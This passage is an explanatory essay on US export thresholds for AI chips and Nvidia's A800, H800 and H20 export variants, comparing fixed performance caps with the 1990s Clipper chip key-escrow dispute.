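# Fixed performance caps on exported AI chips and the objections to key escrow

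## Background: AI chip exports and the key escrow dispute

Since October 2022 the United States has required exporters to obtain a licence before they send the fastest artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Whether a chip needs a licence depends on its measured performance. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, responded by making slower versions for the Chinese market, including the A800, the H800 and the H20, each of which fell below the limits in force when the company designed it. These chips have a performance cap, which is a limit on speed or data transfer that the maker sets before sale and intends to be permanent.

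The US government has pressed companies over the design of commercial chips before. In the 1990s, the Clinton administration tried to persuade telephone makers to adopt an encryption chip whose keys the government would keep. Cryptographers, civil liberties groups and much of the computer industry opposed this policy, known as key escrow, and the government eventually gave it up. A performance cap differs from the escrow chip in that nobody holds a key to it. Whether that difference frees caps from the old objections is debatable, and depends partly on how AI chips work.

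### Training, inference and clusters

Modern AI systems are neural networks, mathematical models whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train a model by running enormous quantities of data through it and correcting the weights a little at each step. Running the finished model, to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. Training is the most computationally demanding part of development, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). A single answer takes far less computation, but a provider may run many copies of a model at once for its users.

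Both activities consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for drawing images, do many of these multiplications at once, and their use for training set off the rapid progress of neural networks around 2010 to 2012. One chip would take far too long to train a leading model, so developers network thousands of chips into a cluster, which Sastry and colleagues define as any amount of computing that can be viewed as a single system. The chips usually sit in one large data centre because communication over longer distances wastes time.

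A cluster's speed depends on three rates, any of which can be the bottleneck, depending on the job. Computing speed is the number of arithmetic operations a chip can perform each second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip reads and writes its own attached memory, which holds the model's weights. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips.

A hypothetical chip performs 500 trillion operations per second and reads 2,000 gigabytes of memory per second. It runs a model with 25 billion weights, which occupy 50 gigabytes. Language models handle text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word, and processing one token takes roughly two operations per weight, or 50 billion operations. If a user gives the model a 10,000-token document, the chip can process all the tokens together. It fetches the weights from memory once, in 25 milliseconds, and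 then needs about a second of arithmetic to apply them to every token. Computing speed is the bottleneck, so a chip with twice the computing speed would finish in about half the time.

Writing the reply is another matter, because the model produces one token at a time and needs all its weights for each. Every fetch again takes 25 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for a single token takes a tenth of a millisecond. Memory bandwidth now holds the chip to about 40 tokens per second, and extra computing speed would bring almost nothing. (Providers soften the problem by answering many users at once, so that one fetch serves many replies.)

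Interconnect bandwidth matters most in training. In a common arrangement, every chip holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. The chips must then pool their corrections to the weights before any of them can begin the next step. If the calculation takes one second and the exchange takes half a second, the arithmetic units sit idle for a third of the time. Halving the interconnect bandwidth lengthens the exchange to a full second, so the units sit idle for half the time. Engineers can avoid some of this delay by overlapping the exchange with the calculation. Even so, a cap on one of the three rates can slow one kind of work considerably and barely affect another.

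### What an export threshold does

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules for commercial technology. Its control list gives each class of sensitive product a code. In October 2022, BIS issued a rule that added the code 3A090 for high-performance chips and a companion code for computers that contain them. In that rule, BIS (2022) cited China's use of advanced computing for military planning, the design of nuclear and other weapons, and surveillance of its citizens. Sending a 3A090 chip to China requires a licence, and BIS reviews most applications under a presumption of denial, which means it refuses them by default.

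An exporter needs a licence for chips above a threshold of this kind and may ship those below it freely unless another rule restricts the sale, such as the restrictions on named Chinese organisations. (A revision of October 2023 added a middle band with a lighter procedure.) An official can apply the threshold using the chip's specifications, without establishing what the buyer intends, which is a considerable advantage when intentions are unclear. The Bureau of Industry and Security observed in the same rule, when justifying a related control, that China's policy of merging its civilian and military industries makes it harder to tell which items serve restricted purposes.

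A clear limit also lets a manufacturer design a chip that falls just below it. The 2022 rule tested both computing speed and interconnect speed, and Nvidia designed its first China-specific chips around the interconnect test, according to an analysis of the 2023 revision by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. This was legal, but BIS concluded that such chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and in the revision it replaced the interconnect test with other measures. Nvidia then produced the H20 to fit the new limits. Chips built to fall below an export limit are called export variants. CSET notes that manufacturers often reduce a chip's performance during testing and packaging, after the silicon has left the factory that made it.

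At first the threshold applied to the movement of chips and largely did not cover their remote use. CSET pointed out in 2023 that Chinese companies could still rent time on advanced chips from cloud providers, including American ones. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 partly closes that gap. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The 3A090 classification remains in use.

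### Key escrow and the Clipper chip

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. By the early 1990s strong encryption was spreading to ordinary businesses and individuals, and American police and intelligence agencies feared that they would no longer be able to understand the calls they wiretapped. On 16 April 1993 the White House responded by announcing the Clipper chip in its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993). Government engineers had developed the chip to go into devices attached to ordinary telephones. It would encrypt calls more strongly than many commercial products did, but would still let officials with legal authorisation listen through key escrow, the storage of copies of decryption keys with a third party from whom the authorities can obtain them.

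The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce Department agency, published the specification as the *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). Each chip had its own permanent key, and two "escrow agents" each held one of its two components. The telephones encrypted a conversation with a separate session key. With the encrypted conversation, the chip transmitted a Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the chip's identification number and an encrypted copy of the session key. Officers who had tapped the line would show both agents their legal authorisation, collect the two components and combine them into the permanent key. They would then use that key to recover the session key and decrypt the call. Neither agent could decrypt a call alone, but the permanent key never changed, so anyone who had once assembled it could in principle decrypt every call that chip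 ever made.

In February 1994 the administration named two escrow agents, NIST and a division of the Treasury Department. The White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) also disclaimed any intention of "mandating the use of a particular technology". Clipper was to be voluntary, but the government encouraged its use. It eased the export of products containing the chip while continuing to restrict the most sophisticated encryption devices. According to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), it also promised to buy Clipper devices in large numbers, hoping that its purchases would lead the wider market to adopt them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that opposed the chip, later obtained documents from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) under freedom of information law. According to EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption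 in the 1990s*, they prove that the FBI thought Clipper-type encryption had to be compulsory.

In mid-1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could bypass the Clipper chip's access field but keep the encryption, so that even officials with the keys could not read the call. Kehl and colleagues attribute the end of Clipper to this discovery and to public opposition. Officials continued to pursue key escrow, however, proposing that private companies hold the keys instead and offering looser export limits to firms that cooperated. Jarvis and Martin point out in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that this effort was still active in 1997, and they attribute its failure mainly to the industry's argument that foreign customers would refuse escrowed products. They rely heavily on 2021 interviews with eleven people from the period, some of whom, they acknowledge,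 had reputations to protect. The dates still favour their account, since a flaw published in 1994 can hardly explain on its own why a policy ended at least three years later.

*Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) dates the final abandonment to 2000 and mentions resistance from some US allies as well as the pressure from industry. Most of the fifteen computer scientists and security experts who wrote it had also written a critique of escrow in 1997. They reconvened because the FBI and the British prime minister were again asking for a way into encrypted communications. They call what the officials wanted exceptional access, a term from a 1996 National Academy of Sciences study that covers any built-in means for authorities to read encrypted data. Key escrow is one form of it. Another is a messaging service that keeps the ability to decrypt its users' messages and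 does so on request.

Alongside escrow, the government limited the strength of the encryption that American companies could sell abroad. Kehl and colleagues report that in 1994 the government would refuse most applications to export software with keys longer than 40 bits, and companies such as Apple and Microsoft had to make foreign versions with weaker encryption or none. Like the H20 and unlike the Clipper chip, these products did not require a third party to hold a key. The White House removed nearly all the limits on retail encryption in September 1999.

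### A restriction without a key

The dispute over Clipper returned in the summer of 2025, this time over AI chips. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that someone could track H20 chips and turn them off remotely (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. US policymakers were meanwhile considering tracking requirements for AI chips, and legislators had proposed a Chip Security Act, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Nvidia cited the Clipper chip as the historical lesson against such ideas in its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, arguing that built-in controls create a single point of failure for hostile actors to exploit.

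A remote off switch resembles key escrow. The chip must distinguish genuine commands from forged ones, so in practice somebody holds a secret credential, and a thief who obtained it could switch off the same chips. The H20's lower speed requires no command. A restriction is keyless if no secret or credential lets anyone, including the maker, later change it, unlock it or use it to inspect the device. An adjustable limit, which an authorised party can raise or lower after sale, needs some kind of key.

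"Keyless" describes how a restriction works, not how strong it is. An owner with the right tools might still defeat a keyless cap. A chip with a keyless cap might also contain a separate feature that somebody controls remotely, which is what the Chinese regulator suspected. Without a key, the government can't adjust the cap after sale either, so if BIS moves the threshold, chips already sold keep the caps they had when they left the factory.

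Clipper combined a stored key with a government effort to make commercial products serve purposes their buyers might not share. A performance cap has no stored key, but the government still indirectly influences the design. No rule orders Nvidia to build a slow chip. The company may make its chips as fast as it can and sell them where the rules allow, but it makes slower ones to sell to Chinese customers. Clipper was also formally voluntary, so "mandate" is an imprecise word for either policy.

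The National Academies' *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018) lists the main arguments against compulsory access to encrypted data: that it would be ineffective, endanger cybersecurity, threaten privacy and civil liberties, put American suppliers at a disadvantage and hamper innovation. Which of these objections depend on somebody holding a key, and which would apply to any product a government had pushed a company to alter?

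## How the limits were written and the chips built to meet them

BIS has written the 3A090 threshold in two main versions, and Nvidia has designed chips for China around both. BIS published numbers that a chip had to stay under, and Nvidia then chose which capabilities of its existing chips to give up. Some objections to key escrow concern a government's influence over commercial products, whoever holds the keys, and the wording of the limits shows fairly exactly how far that influence reached here.

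### The October 2022 test

Under the 2022 text, a chip needed a licence for China only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, totalled across all inputs and outputs in both directions, and also scored at least 4,800 for computing speed. Exporters calculated the score by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation.

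Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers a chip works on. Neural networks often tolerate imprecise numbers, and a chip processes short numbers faster than long ones. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100, which the company launched in 2022, lists exactly twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had limited operations alone, the same chip would have looked fast or slow depending on which figure the exporter quoted. Multiplying by the bit length removes the discrepancy. In BIS's example, 600 trillion 8-bit operations and 300 trillion 16-bit operations both score 4,800.

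The rules also made it hard to understate a chip's performance. Exporters had to report the theoretical maximum, with every processing unit running at once, and BIS assumed this was the highest figure the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. The interconnect condition covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the stated rate, so a maker could not avoid it by lowering the rate with a software setting that the customer could change later.

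BIS counts only a chip's speed on ordinary tables of numbers, which engineers call dense. This lowers the figure for recent Nvidia chips, which can skip part of the work when at least two in every four neighbouring numbers are zero, so Nvidia can advertise double the dense speed. The H100's data sheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with an asterisk. For export purposes the figure is about 989 trillion, which *Otus Supercomputer* (2025), a technical description of a research machine, also gives for the chip.

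BIS did not count the traffic between a chip and its volatile memory, the working memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Memory bandwidth was therefore not part of the test, although it often limits how fast a model generates its replies.

The thresholds closely matched the specifications of Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI chips, puts the A100's speed at 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, which is 4 per cent above the performance threshold. The chip's interconnect bandwidth was 600 gigabytes per second, exactly equal to the bandwidth threshold. The match was probably not an accident, since the Commerce Department had already restricted the A100 by name about six weeks before the rule appeared.

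A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so a designer could avoid the requirement by keeping the chip below one of the two thresholds. A chip with a link of 400 gigabytes per second fell outside 3A090 however fast it computed, and so did a chip with a modest processor and a very fast link. Requiring both conditions probably helped BIS avoid restricting ordinary products. Gaming cards can have high computing speeds, but their owners rarely link thousands of them. Network equipment moves a great deal of data without doing AI calculations, and BIS later told a commenter that it had never meant to control telecommunications equipment.

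### The A800 and the H800

Nvidia slowed the link between chips to meet the limits. A month after BIS issued the rule, Lee (2022), in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, reported that at least two big Chinese server makers were offering products with a new chip, the A800. One of those products had previously used the A100. A distributor's specifications listed a chip-to-chip rate of 400 gigabytes per second for the A800, compared with 600 for the A100. Wayne Lam, an analyst Lee consulted, thought the A800 looked like a repackaged A100 and called the slower link a clear downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips together.

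Nvidia had said that the new limits put about $400 million of sales to China at risk in a single quarter, so it had good reason to move quickly. It told Lee that the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter, which suggests that work began when the government restricted the A100 in August, before the full rule came out. The company's spokesperson said that the chip met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", wording that closely follows BIS's phrase about programmable chips. That statement does not settle whether an owner could undo the cap by some other means. Nvidia would not tell Lee whether it had consulted the Commerce Department about the design, and the department declined to comment. The public record therefore does not show whether officials had seen the A800 before it went on sale.

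The H800 applied the same idea to the newer H100. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its models on H800s. Its paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that Nvidia cut the interconnect bandwidth from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. This was a 56 per cent cut, compared with a third for the A800, because the H100 had started further above the limit. The lower bandwidth slows training on large clusters, although developers can reduce the effect.

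Nvidia changed little else. According to Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, the A800 and H800 contain chips "basically identical" to the originals, apart from the reduced interconnect and, in the H800, slower 64-bit arithmetic. Independent measurements support this. Nvidia sells the H100 both as a module for large servers and as a less powerful plug-in card, and *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) examined the plug-in version of the H800. It had 14,592 basic processing cores and a memory bandwidth of 2,039 gigabytes per second, the same as the H100 card.

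The H800 kept its full computing speed, which gave it a score of more than 15,800, over three times the 2022 threshold. It was also more than three times as fast in raw computing as the A100, which BIS had restricted. In early 2023, a Chinese buyer needed a licence for the A100 but could buy the H800, which had a slower link, without one.

The H800's reduced 64-bit speed is harder to explain. DeepSeek's engineers attribute both it and the slower interconnect to regulatory compliance, but the 3A090 test accounts only for the interconnect. Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100's peak 64-bit speed as 67 trillion operations per second, which would score 4,288. Exporters must use a chip's highest score, and the H100's comes from operations on shorter numbers. Nvidia may have reduced the 64-bit speed to meet another rule, since BIS has separate limits for whole computers and for supercomputers. The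 reduction barely affected AI developers, because 64-bit arithmetic is mainly used for scientific simulation.

### The October 2023 test

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) removed the interconnect condition from 3A090 after finding that export variants could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted chips. In the same document, BIS told a commenter that it "retains this parameter" in the revised entry, but the adopted text contains no transfer rate, and CSET also describes the parameter as removed. A transfer rate remains only in 3A991, a lower entry on the control list that BIS uses mainly to restrict sales to countries such as Iran and North Korea.

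Exporters had also complained that they could not tell how to calculate the computing score, partly because BIS had never defined an "operation". BIS agreed that the instructions were ambiguous and replaced the score with total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, the basic step in multiplying tables of numbers. The formula includes a 2 because data sheets usually count the multiplication and the addition separately. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores. If it can work at several bit lengths, the highest total applies.

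For most chips the result is the same as the 2022 score, but BIS clarified which bit length to use. AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers and keep the running total in 32 bits to avoid rounding errors. The 2022 instructions took the bit length from the longest input or output, so a literal reader might have used 32 and doubled the score. In 2023 BIS specified the bit length of the inputs to the multiplication, which is 16 in this case.

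The second new measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. BIS counts the whole area of every logic die that has non-planar transistors, whose structure rises above the surface of the silicon. CSET says these are typically dies from the 16-nanometre generation of manufacturing or later. It also cites a briefing in which Thea Kendler, an assistant secretary of commerce, said exporters should count the small memories built into the logic die but not the separate stacks of memory beside it.

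BIS used the two measures to define two classes of restricted chip:

- **3A090.a** covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.
- **3A090.b** covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800 and a performance density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92. It also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92.

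The A800 and H800 both had a TPP above 4,800, so once BIS removed the interconnect condition, they needed a licence whatever their density. BIS added the density limit to prevent "the workaround of simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that would together equal the restricted ones.

Suppose a designer divided an H100, which has a TPP of about 15,800 and a die of 814 square millimetres, into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of about 3,950, below 4,800, and a buyer could match the original by ordering four. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its performance density would still be about 19, and all four would need a licence under 3A090.a. The designer also could not mount many small chips on one circuit board and treat them separately. CSET explains that exporters must calculate both TPP and performance density at the highest level of integration,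 up to and including the board.

The density limit doesn't apply below a TPP of 1,600. A chip with a tenth of an H100's TPP would fall just under that and need no licence at any density. On paper, ten of these could still match one H100, though the buyer would have to connect ten separate boards. BIS could have closed more of the gap by setting the floor lower, but that would have caught many more products. CSET suggests that officials wanted to reach weaker datacentre chips without restricting discontinued chips or gaming cards, and that a TPP threshold of 1,600 alone would have restricted those too. The density condition helped because newer designs usually do more computing in a given area than older ones.

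BIS may have derived the density figure of 5.92 from the old threshold of 4,800 and the size of the largest single dies. Dividing 4,800 by 5.92 gives about 811 square millimetres. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres and the A100's 826, and Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia's chips are often as large as current manufacturing permits. A chip that filled the largest practical die and scored exactly 4,800 would therefore have a density of about 5.92, and BIS may have applied that density to smaller chips. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not BIS's own explanation. BIS might equally have started from the A100, whose density is 6.04, and chosen a slightly lower number.

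### What could still go to China freely

The same arithmetic gives the limit on how fast a datacentre chip could be without falling into either class. A chip with a die of 500 square millimetres or less had to have a TPP below 1,600, because anything faster would have had a density of at least 3.2. Between 500 and 750 square millimetres, the ceiling rose by 3.2 points of TPP for each square millimetre, and it levelled off at 2,400. To go beyond 2,400, a designer needed a density below 1.6 and therefore more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, roughly two of the largest dies.

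A company that wanted to sell the fastest unrestricted single-die chip therefore had to use a die of at least 750 square millimetres and keep the chip's TPP just below 2,400. Nvidia already made a die that large for the H100.

BIS set looser limits for chips meant for other uses. A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for datacentres falls outside 3A090 if its TPP is below 4,800. BIS said it did not want the new limits to catch more and more non-datacentre chips over time, and it asked the public for better ways to distinguish them from chips for training large AI systems. According to CSET, officials and lawyers will look for features that only a datacentre needs, such as a socket for a high-bandwidth connection, and at how the company advertises the product. Marketing cannot be measured on the chip, so two chips with the same TPP and density might need different treatment because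 their makers sell them to different customers.

The exclusion probably partly replaces the interconnect condition. Under the 2022 test, a gaming card with a slow link needed no licence, however fast it computed. After BIS removed that condition, the fastest gaming cards would have needed the same licence as an H100 unless the agency made some other provision for them.

It did so with a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), which is available for datacentre chips in 3A090.b and for other chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. To use it for a sale to China, the exporter needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies then have 25 calendar days to review the notification and may refuse it. Exporters may not use the exception for military customers or purposes. CSET compares the procedure to an expedited licence and says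 that Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, for example, would need it for export to China.

BIS gave a separate reason for including the datacentre chips in 3A090.b. It wrote that they were less powerful but that a sufficiently well-resourced buyer could still use them to train large AI systems. It wanted a chance to assess the risk before such chips left the country. Depending on its specifications, a datacentre chip now required a full licence application that BIS would normally refuse, a notification that BIS might accept, or no 3A090 procedure at all.

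The agency was also concerned by reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using them in data centres abroad. In response, it extended the licence requirement, which had applied only to China and Macau, to 43 more countries, and to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever they operated. These changes made it harder to avoid the limits by rerouting shipments, but did not change the performance limits that chip designers had to meet.

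### The H20

BIS announced the revision on 17 October 2023 and scheduled it to take effect a month later. On 9 November, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that Nvidia had responded with three new chips for China, already had samples, and would begin mass production within the next month. The most powerful was the H20. The paper described the chips as "perfectly straddling the line" on both peak performance and performance density.

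The H20's published speed is 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's fastest chip, the B300 of 2025, has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20 and 3.54 times that of the H200, a later version of the H100 with the same computing speed. Those ratios imply that the H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, or roughly 2,370, which closely matches the figure from the published speed.

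The H20 belongs to the same generation as the H100, and Del Sozzo and colleagues report that the products of that generation in their data share a single die design. If the H20 has the H100's die area of 814 square millimetres, its performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. That is below 3.2, and its TPP of 2,368 is below 2,400, so the chip falls outside both parts of 3A090.b.

The table applies both tests to the three export variants and the two chips Nvidia derived them from. The A100 and H100 figures are for the module versions with 80 gigabytes of memory.

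| | A100 | A800 | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second (trillions, dense) | 312 | 312 | 989 | 989 | 148 |
| TPP | 4,992 | 4,992 | 15,824 | 15,824 | 2,368 |
| Die area (mm²) | 826 | 826 | 814 | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 6.0 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) | 600 | 400 | 900 | 400 | 900 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.35 | 3.35 | 4.0 |
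| Licence under the October 2022 test? | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Licence under the October 2023 test? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The speeds are theoretical peaks, as BIS requires. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that Nvidia's advertised figures assume a clock speed that a chip can hold only briefly before it overheats, so real workloads run more slowly than advertised on all five chips.

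Patel and colleagues' description fits the H20's computing speed better than its density. The chip's TPP is 32 points, or 1.3 per cent, below the limit of 2,400, while its density is about 9 per cent below the limit of 3.2. Nvidia could not have raised the density to 3.2 on a die this large without exceeding the TPP limit, because doing so would have required a TPP of about 2,600.

The 2023 revision limited raw computing power much more than the original test had. The H800 had the same TPP as the H100, but it would take nearly seven H20s to match one H100. The H20 also has less than half the TPP of the A100, a chip from 2020. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the B300 delivers nearly 24 times as much TPP per chip as the H20, but only about five times as much per dollar because the H20 is cheaper.

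### Why disabled silicon helps

Chip makers routinely sell dies with some circuits switched off. The full H100 design has 18,432 basic processing cores, but Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the products built from it had 16,896 or 14,592. Large dies nearly always contain defects, so Nvidia includes spare cores and disables faulty ones, which lets it sell many dies it would otherwise scrap. To make an export variant, it can reduce performance much further by disabling working circuits or limiting their speed.

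Reducing a chip's TPP in this way does not shrink its die. BIS counts the whole die, including any unused parts, so performance density falls in proportion to TPP. A die with the H100's area and 15 per cent of its TPP also has 15 per cent of its performance density.

If Nvidia had designed a new chip with a TPP of 2,368 and packed its circuits as tightly as the H100's, the die would have measured about 122 square millimetres. Its performance density would have been 19.4, and it would have needed a full licence under 3A090.a. The H20 has the same TPP but does not need that licence, because its die is nearly seven times as large and its performance density is therefore lower.

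In this case the density limit favoured a large, slowed-down chip over a small, efficient one. This suited Nvidia, which could adapt an existing die instead of designing a new one, and might be able to use some dies with too many defects to become H100s. But each H20 made from a good die used silicon that could have become an H100, and the chip uses only a fraction of the computing power its die could provide. BIS wanted to stop buyers from combining many small chips, and to that extent the limit worked as intended, but it also gave Nvidia a reason to sell China a slowed-down version of one of its best chips.

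### What neither measure counts

TPP and performance density depend only on arithmetic speed and die area. BIS had dropped the interconnect condition, so it no longer limited how fast a datacentre chip could exchange data with others, and it had never limited memory bandwidth. Nvidia could therefore give the H20 high bandwidth of both kinds. Its published interconnect bandwidth is 900 gigabytes per second, the same as the H100's and more than twice the H800's. Its memory bandwidth is 4.0 terabytes per second, about 19 per cent more than the H100's.

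The effect depends on the job. An H100 at peak speed would need about half a second of arithmetic to process the 10,000-token document with the 25-billion-weight model from the earlier example, and an H20 would need about 3.4 seconds. When writing a reply to a single user, a task limited by memory bandwidth, the H100 could produce at most 67 tokens per second and the H20 about 80. Patel and colleagues similarly reported that one of the new chips, which their title identifies as the H20, was over 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running language models. They published that figure before the chip was on general sale, so it was presumably an estimate from the specifications, but the H20's greater memory bandwidth makes it credible for this kind of work.

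In both generations of export variant, Nvidia cut what BIS was measuring at the time and preserved or improved the rest. The H800 kept the H100's computing speed but lost more than half of its interconnect bandwidth, while the H20 kept the interconnect but lost most of the computing speed.

BIS later added memory to 3A090. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the new class, 3A090.c, as covering memory chips that transfer more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of their area. It applies only to memory sold separately. When the maker packages the memory with a processor, as Nvidia does in the H20, the product falls outside 3A090.c, and exporters classify it by its TPP and performance density. In 2025 the government began restricting the H20 beyond what these formulas required.

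## The case that a cap with no key avoids the objections to escrow

If the H20's cap works as Nvidia intends, nobody can use it to change the chip's speed after sale or to find out what the owner is computing. Cryptographers opposed key escrow largely because it would have given outsiders lasting access to other people's messages, so a cap fixed at the factory should avoid much of their criticism.

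Abelson, Anderson and colleagues set out the technical case against escrow in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997), and most of the same group extended it in 2015. They left political and social questions out of the first report. They ignored the differences between Clipper and its successors because they thought all such systems shared two essential elements. The first was a mechanism, separate from normal decryption, that let a third party covertly obtain the readable text. The second was a highly sensitive secret key, or collection of keys, that somebody had to protect for a long time.

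A fixed cap has neither element, but some of the objections might not depend on them. Some of the harms raised in the objections require a secret that a thief could steal. Others require a channel, meaning a route by which someone can reach the device or its data after sale. A few require only that a government has induced a company to change its product, and a cap remains open to those objections.

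No published author appears to have applied the escrow critique to fixed performance caps. The cryptographers were writing about encryption, and those who brought Clipper into the debate over AI chips were arguing about location tracking and remote switches. The comparison below is therefore original, and the cryptographers might not accept all of it.

### Stolen keys and dishonest insiders

An escrow agent holds the keys to many people's secrets in one place, which makes it worth attacking. Abelson and colleagues warned in 1997 that the theft of one key, or a small set, could expose much or all of a company's data. Each encrypted message would also have to indicate where its recovery key was, which would help attackers choose a target. Splitting each key between two agencies, as Clipper did, reduces the danger, but Abelson and colleagues estimated that it at least doubles the agents' costs.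 It also leaves a weak point, because the police must eventually put the whole key together.

By 2015 Abelson and colleagues had a new example of concentrated risk. Intruders had broken into the US Office of Personnel Management, and many federal agencies lost sensitive data because they all relied on that one insecure institution. The group added that engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several holders, but that the police wanted access too quickly for either precaution to be practical.

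This objection depends on a secret that can be stolen, and a cap with no key has none. A thief who stole Nvidia's design files might learn how the company slowed the H20. That could help someone with an H20 in a laboratory, but it wouldn't give the thief control over H20s in other people's data centres. The argument assumes that no key is hidden elsewhere in the chip, for instance in signed firmware that helps enforce the cap.

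Insider abuse requires people who keep some authority over the device or its data. The 1997 report mentions ideology, greed and blackmail as motives, and suggests that a national agency might use its access to help its own country's companies. Abelson and colleagues recount that between 1996 and 2006, insiders at Telecom Italia apparently enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people, including judges, journalists and political leaders, and seem to have done it for money.

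Nobody has comparable authority over a capped chip once the customer owns it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the H20 is a degraded version of the H200, which has over six times the processing power. President Trump later approved the H200 for sale to China. If the H20's cap has no key, that approval did not make existing H20s any faster, because no official or Nvidia employee could unlock them, whether legitimately or for a bribe.

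Insiders can still do damage before the sale. A corrupt official could approve a licence, or a warehouse employee could ship an H100 labelled as an H20. But those risks come with any export control, including controls on machine tools or aircraft parts. Such abuses also undermine the exporting government's policy without making the buyer's data less secure.

### Access without a stolen key

Abuse does not always require a secret. In 2004 and 2005, unknown people tapped the mobile phones of about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister, for ten months. They used an interface for lawful wiretaps in one of Vodafone Greece's telephone switches. The company had not bought the wiretapping function, which came with an upgrade in 2003, so it lacked the auditing tools that would have revealed the misuse. Abelson and colleagues report that the tapping was discovered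 only when some text messages went astray.

The Greek case matters because it involved no database of escrowed keys. The phone switch contained a dormant function for listening to calls, and somebody turned it on. A chip with a remote off switch would also have a dormant function. A fixed cap leaves capacity unused, so an intruder has no such function to activate. Reversing the cap would make the owner's chip faster rather than disable it.

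Escrow also interferes with forward secrecy, a practice in which two devices agree on a fresh key for each conversation and destroy it afterwards. A thief who later obtains the keys to another conversation still can't read the earlier one. Escrow defeats this protection because somebody has to keep a way to recover the old keys in case the police ask. The 2015 paper describes a related problem with authenticated encryption, which uses the same temporary key to hide a message and to prove that nobody has altered it. An outsider with that key could forge messages as well as read them.

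Neither problem arises with a performance cap. A company that trains a model on H20s can encrypt its data and discard its keys just as it would on H100s. The cap limits how fast the chip multiplies numbers, whatever they represent, so it works without access to the user's data.

People who want to enforce export controls see this as a weakness. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the controls assume that somebody can verify who uses a chip and for what, and can detect diversion through third countries, but they provide no means of doing either. An H20 runs just as fast in a weapons laboratory as in a hospital. The paper concludes that governments need additional hardware mechanisms to fill the gap. Such a mechanism would have to report something about the chip or respond to instructions, which would bring back the channel that a fixed cap avoids.

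### Complexity and cost

Much of the 1997 report concerns the infrastructure that escrow would need. More than 800 encryption products already existed worldwide, and over 17,000 American police agencies might have asked for keys. For every request, the escrow agent would have to verify the officer, the court order, the target and the authorised period, then recover the key, send it securely and keep a record. US rules allowed two hours for all this, at any time of day or night. The report estimated that by 2000 such a system might have to cover hundreds of billions of session keys.

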